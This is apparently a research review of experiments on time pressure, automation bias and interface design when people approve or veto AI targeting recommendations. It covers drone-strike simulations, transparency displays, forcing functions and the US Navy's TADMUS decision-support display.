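In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) asked 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy to play a drone pilot deciding whether to attack a group of enemies. Participants had either 4 or 15 seconds to decide, with or without AI advice. They attacked in 96% of the cases where an attack was clearly justified and 2% of those where it clearly was not. In the hard cases, where they had to weigh a military advantage and danger to allied troops against probable harm to civilians, they attacked 60% of the time.

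The researchers had expected that less time would make people rely more on the AI and change their decisions. They report no effect of time or AI advice on the rate of attacks, although participants felt slightly less responsible when they had less time or received AI advice. This offers limited reassurance, because people could have attacked different targets without changing the total number of attacks. The study also doesn't report how accurate the advice was or how often anyone followed it when it was wrong. With 36 participants, it could have missed a moderate effect.

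| Experiment | Time allowed | Effect of less time when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tatasciore and Loft, assigning uncrewed vehicles | 12 s or 25 s | People caught fewer errors |
| Haduong and Smith, spotting fake reviews | 30 s or no limit | People resisted wrong advice less, mainly when it came with an explanation |
| Hua and colleagues, matching faces | 2 s, 5 s or 10 s | No significant change, with only two errors at each speed |
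| Rosbach and colleagues, estimating tumour cells | Time limit or none | Reversals no more frequent, but estimates further from the truth |
| Salatino and colleagues, simulated drone strikes | 4 s or 15 s | Not reported |

The results may be mixed because extra time helps people catch errors only if they can use it to check something. Participants in the vehicle task could compare the vehicles while deciding whether to accept the advice. In the face-matching task, the photographs disappeared before the system gave its verdict, so people had unlimited time to answer but nothing new to look at. The experiments were not designed to test this explanation, and they differ in many other ways. But it fits the earlier example of the approval screen, where another minute would do little to help an officer who has no video.

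### Calling on the software by choice

In most of these experiments, the advice appeared whether or not people wanted it. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, let participants decide when to ask for it. They analysed data from 16 people, mostly students at MIT, who matched missiles to missions. The software could produce a complete plan at once. The plan always met the firm requirements, such as the right warhead, but was usually not the best available.

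Participants had five minutes to plan in the easier scenario. In the harder one, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving ninety seconds to replan. The odds of asking the software for help were twice as high in the harder scenario (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42), and the quality of the plans did not differ significantly. However, the harder scenario not only gave people less time but also required a second plan, so they might have asked for help again even without a tight deadline.

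The best plan under pressure came from a participant who asked the software for a complete solution and then changed the assignments of two missiles. Several others said afterwards that they should have used the software but had felt too rushed to think of it. Time pressure can therefore also lead people to neglect a good tool, which experiments don't measure if they count only how often people accept wrong advice. However, this software never proposed anything forbidden, and a poor match between missile and mission makes a plan somewhat less effective, which is a much smaller mistake than striking a drilling rig.

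### Learning from a result that comes late

Officers could learn to distrust a faulty system if they found out promptly when it had misled them. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied what happens when people learn the result only after a series of decisions. They analysed 26 people playing a naval game against a computer opponent. Each player had five aircraft to divide between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. Two AI advisers, one for defence and one for attack, recommended how many aircraft to send. Every minute, players had 30 seconds to make a decision while the game continued. Each player completed six games of up to seven minutes.

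Both advisers were imperfect. The defensive one tended to send aircraft immediately and in groups, although players scored better by sending them late and a few at a time. The timing of attacks mattered less, yet after a bad game players often began attacking later and left their defensive strategy alone. Among players who kept the same defensive strategy after a bad game, those who had been attacking early changed their timing significantly more often than those who had been attacking late (p = 0.027). This difference depended significantly on whether the game had gone well or badly (p = 0.002).

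Parakh and Feigh suggest that players associated defeat with too little defence and held back aircraft to defend. Headquarters staff could make a similar mistake. If they learn the day after a strike that it killed civilians, they may blame the software that chose the weapon when the error came from the software that identified the target. All the players had the same 30 seconds, so the experiment doesn't show whether time pressure made the problem worse. The advisers were small programs trained only for this game, and the researchers inferred the players' reasoning from their moves.

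### Students, volunteers and trained crews

Most participants in this research were students or online volunteers. They are adequate for testing whether a display draws attention away from contrary evidence, because trained operators have limited attention too. Researchers can also recruit enough volunteers to compare several designs. But their error rates can't be used to estimate those of an air-defence crew. A volunteer who learned the symbols an hour ago may follow the software out of ignorance, whereas a trained operator would recognise at once that a track was behaving like an airliner.

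Expertise seems to reduce automation bias but not eliminate it. In Rosbach and colleagues' study, pathologists relied less on the AI if they had more professional experience or were more confident in their unaided estimates. But even these specialists gave up some correct answers. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* concludes from aviation that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. Experience with automation can also increase reliance. One participant in Boussemart and colleagues' experiment, a seasoned US Air Force officer, said that years of computer-aided flight planning had taught him to trust the computer and accept a plan that was good enough.

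Laboratory experiments differ from work in a headquarters in ways that could bias the results in either direction. Participants' mistakes harm no one and no superior is waiting for the list, so they may take less care than an officer would. But they often know that the experiment is about mistakes, and they see mistakes far more often than they would with a good operational system. Hua and colleagues' participants saw six wrong verdicts in about 22 minutes. An officer who spends 29 minutes on each proposal gets through about 16 in an eight-hour shift. If the software is right 99.9% of the time, the officer will see a wrong proposal about once in 60 shifts, after nearly a thousand correct ones. An hour-long experiment cannot show whether anyone would still be checking for errors after that many correct proposals.

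## Experiments on interface features that could save time or improve judgement

An interface can save an officer time by finding and arranging evidence, or by making it easier to press "approve". Measuring time alone doesn't distinguish between the two, so a test of an interface also has to count the mistakes that people fail to catch.

### Approving each attack or vetoing it

In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) compared management by exception with interfaces that left firing to the operator. They used the same four-drone simulation that Cummings and Mitchell used to estimate operators' capacity. Twelve people each supervised two 30-minute missions against 19 targets.

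In three versions of the interface, the operator armed and fired every weapon. One showed the schedule as a table, another showed it as a coloured timeline, and a third added warnings of busy periods to the timeline and suggested how to relieve them. In the fourth version, the software armed and fired the weapons itself after showing a veto box for up to 30 seconds. Sometimes a message appeared saying that something on the list was no longer a target, and an operator who missed it could destroy something the drones were supposed to spare.

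Management by exception did best on several measures, including the overall score and the time drones spent waiting. In the busier mission, though, only its lead over the version with warnings was statistically significant (p = 0.032). Operators wrongly destroyed eight targets in all, seven of them in the busier mission. They made more of these mistakes with the table and the veto box than with the other two versions, but there were far too few mistakes to establish a difference (p = 0.878).

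Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, nevertheless see automation bias in the veto group's mistakes, and they doubt that management by exception is acceptable where a wrongly released weapon would do great harm. Their caution is sensible, but this experiment lends it little support, because only three people used each version and those who fired every weapon by hand from the table also made more mistakes. The veto box also did not clearly reduce operators' mental workload. Those who used it answered their commanders' questions no faster than those with the table, perhaps because it takes effort to follow events they are not controlling.

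Earlier experiments by Heath Ruff and colleagues, which Cummings and Mitchell cite, are also inconclusive. Management by consent gave the best performance and situation awareness in one experiment but made no difference in a later one. The better argument for consent is still that the attack stops if nobody answers.

People asked for consent may not know what they are consenting to. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a conflict, either because the instruction had incompatible goals or because the aircraft's automation was about to carry it out incorrectly. The pilots could have refused or intervened, but they often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure. They were most likely to miss the automation's errors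 when it did more than they expected.

Olson and Sarter blame poor feedback and the difficulty of predicting what the automation would do. An officer approving a strike on the truck in the village could have the same difficulty, because the approval might also let the software choose when to launch, or let the missile follow the truck into the next street. A button labelled "Launch now at this truck, can abort for 40 seconds" would take a second or two longer to read than "Approve", but the officer would know what the click does.

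### Showing the software's reasons

Researchers who study transparency often use a three-level model by Jessie Chen and colleagues. At the first level, the screen shows what the software is trying to do. The second level adds the reasons for the software's advice, and the third adds the expected outcome and how uncertain it is. The levels resemble Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, applied to the software instead of the battlefield.

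*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known test, which came out of IMPACT, a US military research project on controlling mixed teams of air, ground and sea vehicles. Participants gave orders to such a team, and a software agent proposed a preferred plan and a backup for each mission. The preferred plan was wrong in three out of eight missions because the agent lacked outside information, such as the commander's intent or fresh intelligence. Participants performed better and trusted the agent more when the screen showed more of the three levels of transparency. Their response times and workload did not increase.

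The design suits the case of the truck and the bus, because the person could have information the software lacked. But people have a strong reason to check an agent that is wrong three times in eight. No army would knowingly field targeting software that bad, and officers might read the same explanations much less carefully if the software were nearly always right.

In related work that tested the display of uncertainty separately, Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) found that adding this information did not raise operators' trust further (*Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*). In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), an evaluation of a similar interface, users seemed to find the screen less usable when it showed uncertainty, but they performed better. Armed forces that choose screens by asking officers which they prefer could therefore pick one that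 leads to worse performance.

#### Why more information need not take longer

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) describes an experiment in which 131 students assigned uncrewed vehicles to 200 missions. Software that was right 75% of the time recommended one of two vehicles. In half of the missions, the screen showed only how the software weighed travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery. In the other half, it also showed which local conditions the software had taken into account and how they changed the result. With the fuller display, students used the advice more accurately, made correct decisions faster and reported less workload.

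The display probably saved time because it did the students' calculations for them. It also made some mistakes easy to see. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of the task in which the map showed a symbol for each condition that mattered, such as heavy traffic on the route. If the software had left out a condition, the symbol for it was missing from the graph of the calculation, so a participant could find the error by comparing the map with the graph. This works only when the screen shows the facts separately from the software's analysis of them. An officer can't notice that the software left out the bus if the bus appears nowhere else on the screen.

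In Tatasciore and Loft's experiment with 12- and 25-second limits, a more transparent display helped people use automated advice more accurately, but it did not cancel the harm from the shorter limit. Tatasciore and Loft point out that time pressure can also affect how people process the extra information. A commander who installs a better display therefore can't expect to halve the review time without harming performance. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, by Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, found that letting operators choose how much information they see did not improve accuracy over a fixed level.

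#### Explanations that persuade too well

An explanation can also make people agree with advice they should reject. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft review two earlier vehicle-assignment experiments in which transparency made participants more inclined to agree with advice. Participants also got better at telling good advice from bad, but mostly by accepting more of the good advice. In an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, greater transparency made participants less likely to reject wrong advice and worse at telling it from good advice.

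How reliable people expect software to be seems to matter a good deal to whether transparency helps them catch its mistakes. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff and colleagues told participants before each block of missions how reliable the software was. Transparency helped people reject the software's mistakes when it was less reliable. When it was highly reliable, transparency did not correct their tendency to accept its mistakes, perhaps because they no longer examined the display closely. Officers using targeting software that had done well in trials would be in this second situation.

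In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found the same effect in tasks that did not involve vehicles. Explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Language models could make this worse because, as the fake-review experiment with ChatGPT suggested, they can write convincing reasons for almost anything. For the truck, a model might write that the vehicle carries a rack of tubes and has parked beside a road from which rockets were launched last week. Both statements could be true of a drilling rig. They would help an officer who then checks the tubes in the video, but mislead one who counts them as two more pieces of evidence.

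#### Leaving out the recommendation

If explanations encourage agreement, a designer might keep the information and drop the recommendation. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tried this with 142 students. Each student did 120 missions, half with recommendations and half without, and had up to 60 seconds for each mission.

Recommendations helped the students choose faster and more accurately, but made them worse at noticing when the displayed information was wrong. The extra information significantly improved their choices only when it came with a recommendation. So the students examined the information more closely when they had to decide by themselves, but this didn't lead them to choose better vehicles.

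That complicates the earlier experiments, in which automating the information seemed safer than automating the decision. Which result matters more depends on the task. When sending a drone to search a bay, Gegoff and colleagues' results support using a recommendation, since a slightly wasteful choice does little harm. In a strike, a false item on the screen may get people killed, so it is worth losing a few seconds and some efficiency to keep the officer able to notice it.

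### Setting goals and limits in advance

Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed in 2007 that operators should delegate to automation much as a coach calls a play. In their Playbook system, the operator picks a prepared play such as "watch this road" and adds as much detail as seems useful, such as the drones to use, the route and the areas to avoid. The software plans the rest within those limits. This saves the operator time because the play is already defined, and the operator can still take over a single drone when the play doesn't fit.

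Two years earlier, Parasuraman, Miller and three colleagues had published three experiments with a simple version. Participants supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag. The interface with plays increased the share of missions they won and shortened the missions when the opponent's behaviour was unpredictable. They did best when they could use both plays and direct control, though this slightly increased their workload. The advantage of flexible interfaces disappeared when participants supervised eight robots instead of four, possibly because choosing how to delegate also takes attention.

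Prepared plays also leave out whatever their designers overlooked. Clare, Cummings and colleagues (2012) call automated planners "brittle" because such planners can account only for the variables that designers identified as critical. For example, a planner could not route a strike around school buses if its designers had not thought to include them.

Language models let operators give instructions in ordinary words rather than a fixed vocabulary. *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (2026) describes a working prototype for controlling several vehicles, including by voice. Its design splits the operator's intention into smaller tasks, which the operator previews and approves before any vehicle moves. *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (2025) describes fixed limits that the model cannot override, such as a minimum altitude, forbidden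 areas and a battery reserve. *GURU* (2026) divides the work similarly in a simulated mission in contested conditions. The operator sets the intent and limits, authorises actions and deals with exceptions, while the aircraft handle their own movement and coordination.

Letting operators give orders in ordinary language adds a new kind of mistake, because the model may misunderstand them. Suppose an operator says "keep an eye on the trucks by the school and stay clear of it", and the model takes "it" to mean the road instead of the school. The preview would show the wrong area. The operator may fail to notice, which is the problem Olson and Sarter's pilots had, and checking the preview may use up the time saved in giving the order. A fair test would plant such misreadings and compare the total time, including checks, with that of a fixed menu of plays.

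The limits of an approval matter more than its wording. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a civilian example, an AI agent that runs chemical measurements. A person approves each campaign once, and the approval covers its objective, its method, a list of samples, the volume of each injection and a budget. The agent can't approve its own campaign, measure a sample that isn't on the list or exceed the budget, and a stop control blocks further submissions until someone deliberately releases it. A military counterpart might authorise attacks on three particular launchers, with one type of weapon, until noon, so that the officer gives one approval instead of three. But launchers can move and civilians can arrive nearby, which doesn't happen with chemical samples, so the officer would still need to see the surroundings shortly before each strike.

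### Making people think before they accept

Some designers deliberately slow people down with "cognitive forcing functions", named after practices such as the diagnostic time-out, when doctors stop to consider what else could explain the symptoms. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested three of them on 199 people who were changing the ingredients of meals with help from a simulated AI. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's advice, some had to click to see it, and some had to wait for it.

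Together, the three measures reduced overreliance, meaning agreement with wrong advice, compared with showing only the advice and an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. People who enjoy demanding thought benefited more than others, so an army shouldn't assume that every officer would benefit equally.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) added time pressure, which the previous experiment lacked. In its second experiment, 316 online participants spent 20 minutes choosing medicines for imaginary alien patients by applying logical rules. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw the advice at once, while others had to answer before seeing it and could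 then change their answer. Half of the participants worked with a timer that counted down a recommended 60 seconds per patient and turned red at zero, though nothing else happened if they went over.

| | Time per puzzle | Followed inferior or wrong advice | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timer, advice at once | 76 s | 41% | 0.77 |
| No timer, own answer first | 79 s | 36% | 0.79 |
| Timer, advice at once | 41 s | 59% | 0.74 |
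| Timer, own answer first | 55 s | 44% | 0.76 |

Without the timer, the order made no significant difference. With it, people who saw the advice immediately sped up most and followed much more of the bad advice. Answering before seeing the advice took 14 seconds longer and cut overreliance by 15 percentage points. Accuracy scores did not differ significantly, partly because an inferior medicine still earned half a point. A strike on a drilling rig mistaken for a launcher is not partly correct, so overreliance (third column) probably matters more for strike decisions than the accuracy score (fourth column).

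Whether people can spare 14 seconds depends on the setting. At the headquarters, 14 seconds for each of 1,000 proposals a day adds up to just under four hours, less than 1% of the reviewers' time. In the village, it would take about a third of the officer's forty seconds, though the truck will stay for another six minutes. On the ship facing the faster missile, it would leave the officer two seconds. The 14-second figure comes from logic puzzles and would differ for video, but forced reflection clearly belongs where commanders have created the time pressure and can ease it.

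A forcing step also needs to give the officer something to think about. Having to type a classification before seeing the software's label will make an officer look at the video, if there is one, but an officer can tick a box saying "I have considered the alternatives" without considering any. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) applies the idea to plans that generative AI writes and people review before the system carries them out. It cites evidence that too much friction can increase mental load and worsen performance.

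### Automation that adapts to workload

Adaptive automation takes over tasks when a person is busy and returns them when the workload drops. In a 2009 experiment, Parasuraman, Keryl Cosenzo and Ewart de Visser had people supervise air and ground vehicles while identifying targets, planning routes, answering messages and watching for changes on a map. One group did everything by hand, a second always had software that recognised targets, and a third had that software only when a person began to miss changes on the map.

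Both kinds of automation improved people's awareness and reduced their workload, and the adaptive kind did so more. The designers directly measured how well the person was coping, which is a better trigger than guessing how busy the next ten minutes will be. However, they automated target recognition. In a strike, armed forces promise to leave that judgement to a person, and the software would take it over when the person was least able to check it. Automating camera steering and routine messages would be safer.

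Temporarily handing an automated task back to people can also help. In 1996, Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy had people monitor automated engine gauges while doing other flying tasks. Some participants took over the gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the session, and afterwards they caught more of the automation's failures. A command centre has time for those ten minutes of extra work when it is quiet, but not during an attack.

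The warnings of busy periods in the four-drone experiment show how such help can backfire. Software highlighted moments when several drones would need attention together by muting the rest of the timeline, and suggested delaying a target. In the busier mission, the operators who had this help did worst. Warnings for the next five minutes were highly likely to come true and those for 10 or 15 minutes ahead much less so, but operators under stress treated them alike. They kept asking for delays to perfect the later schedule while drones needed immediate attention. Without being told how to cope, one overloaded operator concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets, while another tried to manage all four and missed six. Two people are weak evidence, but a system that tells an overloaded operator which drones can safely wait looks more promising than one that gives them future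 problems to deal with as well.

An interface could also adapt to the person and the case. Swaroop and colleagues divided their participants into two halves by how readily they followed bad advice. On hard puzzles under time pressure, the more compliant half scored 55% when they saw the advice at once and 70% when they had to answer first. The other half scored about the same either way, so answering first only slowed them down. This analysis was exploratory and needs to be replicated before an army uses it to decide which interface each officer gets. In Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, people who had worked against a timer stayed fast after it disappeared, so an interface that slows down when a rush is over may not restore careful checking by itself.

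### Ranking the doubtful cases

A headquarters that can't examine everything carefully could have its software flag the recommendations most likely to be wrong. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft tested a basic version by giving half of their students labels showing whether the software was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each recommendation. When the software was only somewhat confident, these students took longer and rejected more of the wrong advice, but also more of the right advice. Overall, the labels brought no benefit, with or without the fuller explanation.

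Other results are mixed. Tatasciore and colleagues note that alarms with an intermediate stage, such as "potentially too high", have helped people judge whether to respond. Pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft were less prone to automation bias when they could see how the system's confidence changed, but many rejected all advice with low confidence. In two studies of a colour-judging task by Megan Bartlett and Jason McCarley, showing the aid's certainty as a rating, odds or a percentage did not help. These findings suggest that the "94%" on the officer's screen may not help much either.

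A low-confidence label can improve decisions only if people have a way to resolve the doubt. *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* describes a design in which a drone delays its action when an object is ambiguous or the risk is high, and presents the relevant information to the operator, who then has more time to examine the case. Under a fixed forty-second limit, an officer who sees a low-confidence warning can do little except change their guess.

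Ranking also takes time away from the cases at the bottom. Suppose the headquarters' software marks 200 of its 1,000 daily proposals as doubtful, and reviewers spend half their time on those. Each doubtful case then gets 72 minutes and each of the others 18, in place of 29 for all. If reviewers catch 90% of the errors in the doubtful group and 70% in the rest, compared with 80% when they treat all cases alike, the result depends on where the 100 errors are:

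| Errors among the 200 doubtful cases | Errors caught in all |
|---|---|
| 30 | 76 |
| 50 | 80 |
| 80 | 86 |

With these invented catch rates, ranking helps only if the doubtful fifth contains more than half of the errors. If the software mislabels drilling rigs as launchers with high confidence, those errors will fall in the other group, which reviewers now check less carefully than before. The headquarters could test for this by having reviewers spend the full 72 minutes on a random sample of the confident cases and counting the errors they find.

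### Redesigning the approval screen

The officer in the village has only a map, the symbol marked "rocket launcher, 94%" and two buttons. A redesigned screen would open on live video of the truck and its surroundings, with the software's label hidden until the officer has chosen "launcher", "something else" or "can't tell". It would then show four short blocks of text:

- **Age.** Video: live. Report of rocket fire from this road: 6 days old. Map of civilian buildings: 14 months old.
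- **Evidence against.** The tubes differ in length. A well-drilling company works in this district.
- **Unknown.** Nobody has tested the software on drilling rigs. No camera covers the far side of the truck.
- **Civilians nearby.** School bus at 40 metres, stationary, children boarding. School at 120 metres.

Showing a date for each item is better than showing one for the whole screen, because live video can make a 14-month-old map look current. Stale data was also a cause of the strike at Minab in Iran. Reading the dates takes a few seconds, and the labels alone may have little effect, as with Bryant and Smith's late map. The software could instead block approval until somebody has confirmed the civilian map against a recent image. That may take minutes, so it would be practical in a headquarters but too slow for the ship's officer.

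Showing the evidence against the label adds reading time, but saves the officer from searching for it. Doroftei and colleagues, who study screens for defence against drones, list resolving contradictory sensor inputs among the demanding tasks that operators perform under time pressure. The US Navy has tested a display that lists the evidence for and against a threat. Finding the contrary evidence is difficult. Software that mistakes pipes for launch tubes will not list the pipes as a reason for doubt, so that objection has to come from another source, such as an analyst or a second program trained on civilian vehicles. A language model could draft objections quickly, but it could also invent some, so each objection should link to the image or report behind it.

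| Addition | Effect on review time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Age of each item | Costs seconds to read, and minutes if someone has to update the data | A warning about a late map did not help in Bryant and Smith's experiment |
| Evidence against | Costs reading time, saves searching | Indirect: fuller reasons improved decisions about vehicles, but sometimes increased agreement |
| What is unknown | Costs reading time, and may prompt a delay | Performance rose and usability seemed to fall in *Intelligent Agent Transparency* |
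| Civilians nearby | Saves searching the map, adds time for judgement | The vehicle-assignment tasks did not include civilians |
| Officer's own answer before the label | About 14 s on puzzles | Less overreliance under time pressure, in Swaroop and colleagues' experiment |

Designers can remove the 94% confidence figure or move it to a second page, because the experiments on confidence labels provide little support for keeping it in the largest type on the screen.

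The buttons should also change, so that the officer can strike now, hold until the bus has left, request another view, or reject the strike. Next to them, the screen should show an estimated range for how long the truck will stay, instead of a forty-second countdown. Holding uses three minutes of the engagement window and almost none of the officer's attention, provided the software tracks the bus and prompts the officer again before firing.

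Watching ten seconds of video, classifying the truck, and reading and weighing the four blocks might take 35 seconds, though this is a guess. If the officer has 40 seconds, that leaves five, which a hesitant officer would use up. Six minutes would be ample. The same screen would hinder an air-defence officer who has 16 seconds. In that time, one line of contrary evidence, such as "climbing, on an airline route", is about as much as anyone could use, and the captain has to decide the rest before the missile appears.

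An army could use the mislabelled drilling rigs to compare the two screens. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a similar check for people who approve the actions of AI agents. Evaluators insert proposals that look harmless but contain a material error, block them before they can take effect, and record how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. If the approvals are a formality, the system has more autonomy in practice than its settings indicate. The army would have to include real launchers too, because officers who see many doubts on the screen may reject everything. It should also repeat the test after some months of use, when officers have seen "Unknown: far side of the truck" several hundred times and may have stopped reading it.

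## Simulations and exercises with military personnel

Most of the experiments on interface features were run on students or online volunteers, usually with one feature at a time. In the 1990s, the US Navy combined several features in a single display and tested it with experienced officers. The programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), began after the USS Stark did not fire on an aircraft that then attacked it, and the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner.

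TADMUS concentrated on the two people who decide whether a warship fires at an aircraft, the commanding officer and the tactical action officer. They work in the ship's combat information centre with a team that reports what the radar and other sensors detect. Near a coast, they may deal with a dozen suspicious aircraft and ships at once, some in a neighbouring country's airspace and some not answering the radio.

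### How experienced officers decide

Before designing anything, the programme's researchers wanted to know how such officers make decisions. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) describes an analysis of 14 real incidents faced by commanders of Aegis cruisers, warships with an advanced air-defence system. The analysts identified 183 decisions, 103 of which involved working out what was going on. In about 87% of those 103, the officers matched events to something they had experienced before. In the other 13%, they constructed a story that could explain facts that seemed to conflict, much as jurors do with evidence.

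The remaining 80 decisions concerned what to do. Officers used the response they associated with that type of situation in 95% of cases and compared several options in 5%. They expected 20 of the 80 decisions to settle the incident. They made the others to get more information (14), manage resources (22) or put the ship in a better position (24). A screen with only "approve" and "reject" buttons would not let officers make most of these choices.

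The figures fit the psychologist Gary Klein's theory of recognition-primed decision-making. In the simplest case, an expert recognises the situation and does what has worked before. In a harder case, the expert imagines carrying out that response, looks for problems, and adjusts or replaces it if necessary. Listing every option and scoring each against weighted criteria takes too long when an aircraft is approaching.

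The 87% figure measures how often officers rely on recognition, not how often they are right, and it depends on how the analysts classified each decision afterwards. Recognition is risky near a coast because harmless and hostile aircraft can behave alike. Officers generally don't regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as a threat and are more suspicious of one below 10,000, but many aircraft fly in between. A pilot who slows down at low altitude may be trying to aim better or may have an innocent reason. Officers use about a dozen such clues, and two or three are rarely enough to tell whether an aircraft is hostile.

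The researchers then put six pairs of officers through four scenarios on simulated versions of the Navy's existing displays. Each lasted about 25 minutes and had 11 to 14 contacts that needed attention. The officers made an average of 14 errors that could have cost lives or caused serious political embarrassment, and they did only half of what the rules of engagement required. Overloaded memory contributed to many of the errors. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that officers confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, remembered descending aircraft as climbing, and kept to their first judgement of a track whatever it did later.

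### The TADMUS display

Suppose an aircraft flying towards the ship was at 14,000 feet a minute ago and is now at 10,000. On the older displays, an officer had to remember the first figure and subtract the second while also checking three or four other aircraft. The new display drew the aircraft's path as a side view, with altitude plotted against distance from the ship, so the officer could see the descent at a glance. It also showed how close the aircraft had to come to hit the ship and how far the ship's weapons could reach. The designers called this module the track history, and later the track profile.

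The response manager, directly below it, was a row of bars for actions such as warning the pilot or jamming the aircraft's radar. Each bar ran from the earliest to the latest point at which the action would work, and a moving pointer showed where the aircraft was. Colours distinguished the actions the team had taken from those still to come. This is more useful than a countdown alone because it also shows the officer how long it is safe to wait.

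The first version had four other modules, including a track summary, which gave the current speed, course and altitude in labelled columns. *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, by Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, describes this version in detail. Another module, the comparison to normal values, used coloured squares to show how well each clue fitted a typical threat or non-threat. If the officer moved the cursor over the square for the aircraft's radar, the display might identify the radar as a type carried by F-1 fighters, which can launch Exocet anti-ship missiles. Normally the officer would have had to ask a colleague for this information. A priority list ranked the contacts and showed the latest alert and next action for each.

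The last module, basis for assessment, listed the evidence for and against the current judgement of a track, and the assumptions an officer would have to accept to agree with that judgement. For example, an officer might have to assume that an aircraft was carrying a weapon to treat it as a threat. An officer who saw that assumption listed could send a friendly aircraft to look. The designers hoped the module would make officers less likely to notice only confirming evidence, and so prevent attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft.

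The designers chose to support decisions without automating them. They distinguished command displays, which tell users what to do, from status displays, which describe the situation and give reasons. An officer who sees only the word "engage" has to work backwards to find out whether it is justified. Officers who tried early versions wanted to see the raw data before deciding to fire, so the display kept it available for every contact.

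In practice, the display still automated some of the judgment. Its software labelled tracks as threats or non-threats, ranked contacts by priority, and suggested when to act. The officers in the main test noticed this and asked to override the priorities and threat assessments. They also wanted more contacts on the list, which the designers planned to lengthen from 10 to 18.

### The test with eight expert teams

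Eight teams of experienced officers tried the display in a simulated combat information centre. Each team ran two scenarios with the new display alongside the usual ones and two with only the usual displays, and the researchers varied the order. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions with a great many contacts, several of them highly ambiguous.

At set times, the researchers asked each team which contacts mattered most and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. With the new display, teams named significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario (p < 0.05). There was no difference late in the scenario, perhaps because the dangerous contacts had become obvious by then. An officer who recognises a critical contact sooner has more options and more time to judge it, so this is good evidence that a display can give officers more time for review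 without making them think faster.

Teams with the display were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats (p < 0.05). They were no more likely to warn aircraft or to aim fire-control radar at them. Experts who scored the runs disagreed about how to interpret this result, because these actions can be provocative, and a commander who understands the situation clearly may have good reason to avoid them.

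Morrison and colleagues' summary says that teams using the display sent significantly fewer messages to clarify the tactical situation, but their detailed results vary by type of message. Teams exchanged sensor readings significantly less often (p < 0.05), since the display already showed them. About a fifth of all messages were for clarification. With the display, a smaller share of these concerned speed, altitude, radar signals or the identity of tracks, but questions about where a track was on the map were just as common, because the map and the new display were not linked.

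The display saved the officers some talking in other ways. In one run, a commanding officer heard the tactical action officer order a warning, looked at the track history and saw the reason immediately. The researchers had thought teams might spend the saved time discussing what an aircraft intended or what to do next, but they found no difference in the amount of such discussion. The officers may have used the time to think silently, but the recordings can't show that they did.

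The results omit the number of friendly or neutral aircraft that teams wrongly engaged with and without the display. This is a serious gap because a display that makes crews defend themselves sooner could also make them shoot at more airliners. The scoring offers some reassurance, since experts gave credit for defence against real threats and the teams did not become more provocative. The officers rated the list of evidence for and against highly as a way to avoid such mistakes, but those ratings are only opinions. The earlier trial on the old displays recorded two incorrect engagements, both of F-1 fighters. Hutchins and colleagues counted them as errors because one team had not established its target's identity and the other had not warned its target or aimed radar at it. They did not conclude that the aircraft were harmless.

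The test also did not show which modules helped. The researchers lacked the resources to test them separately, so the benefit could have come almost entirely from the altitude drawing. Observers who checked once a minute found the officers looking at the new display 66% of the time, mostly at its upper half, which contained the track summary, track profile and response manager. Officers said the list of evidence, in the lower half, helped substantially when the data conflicted and they had time to read it. The coloured squares were unpopular, and the designers dropped them from the next version.

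#### What became of the display

The next version, DSS-2, combined the map with the other modules on two touch screens. It gave each high-priority track a button along the bottom, and the buttons changed places as priorities changed, which drew the officer's attention away from a track they had been watching for too long. *A Benchmark Usability Study of the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Schmorrow, 1998) tested how easily people could use DSS-2 for tasks such as checking whether an aircraft was within range. DSS-2 missed its target of 90% successful completion and its target for ease of use, but participants were satisfied with it and all of them said they enjoyed working with it.

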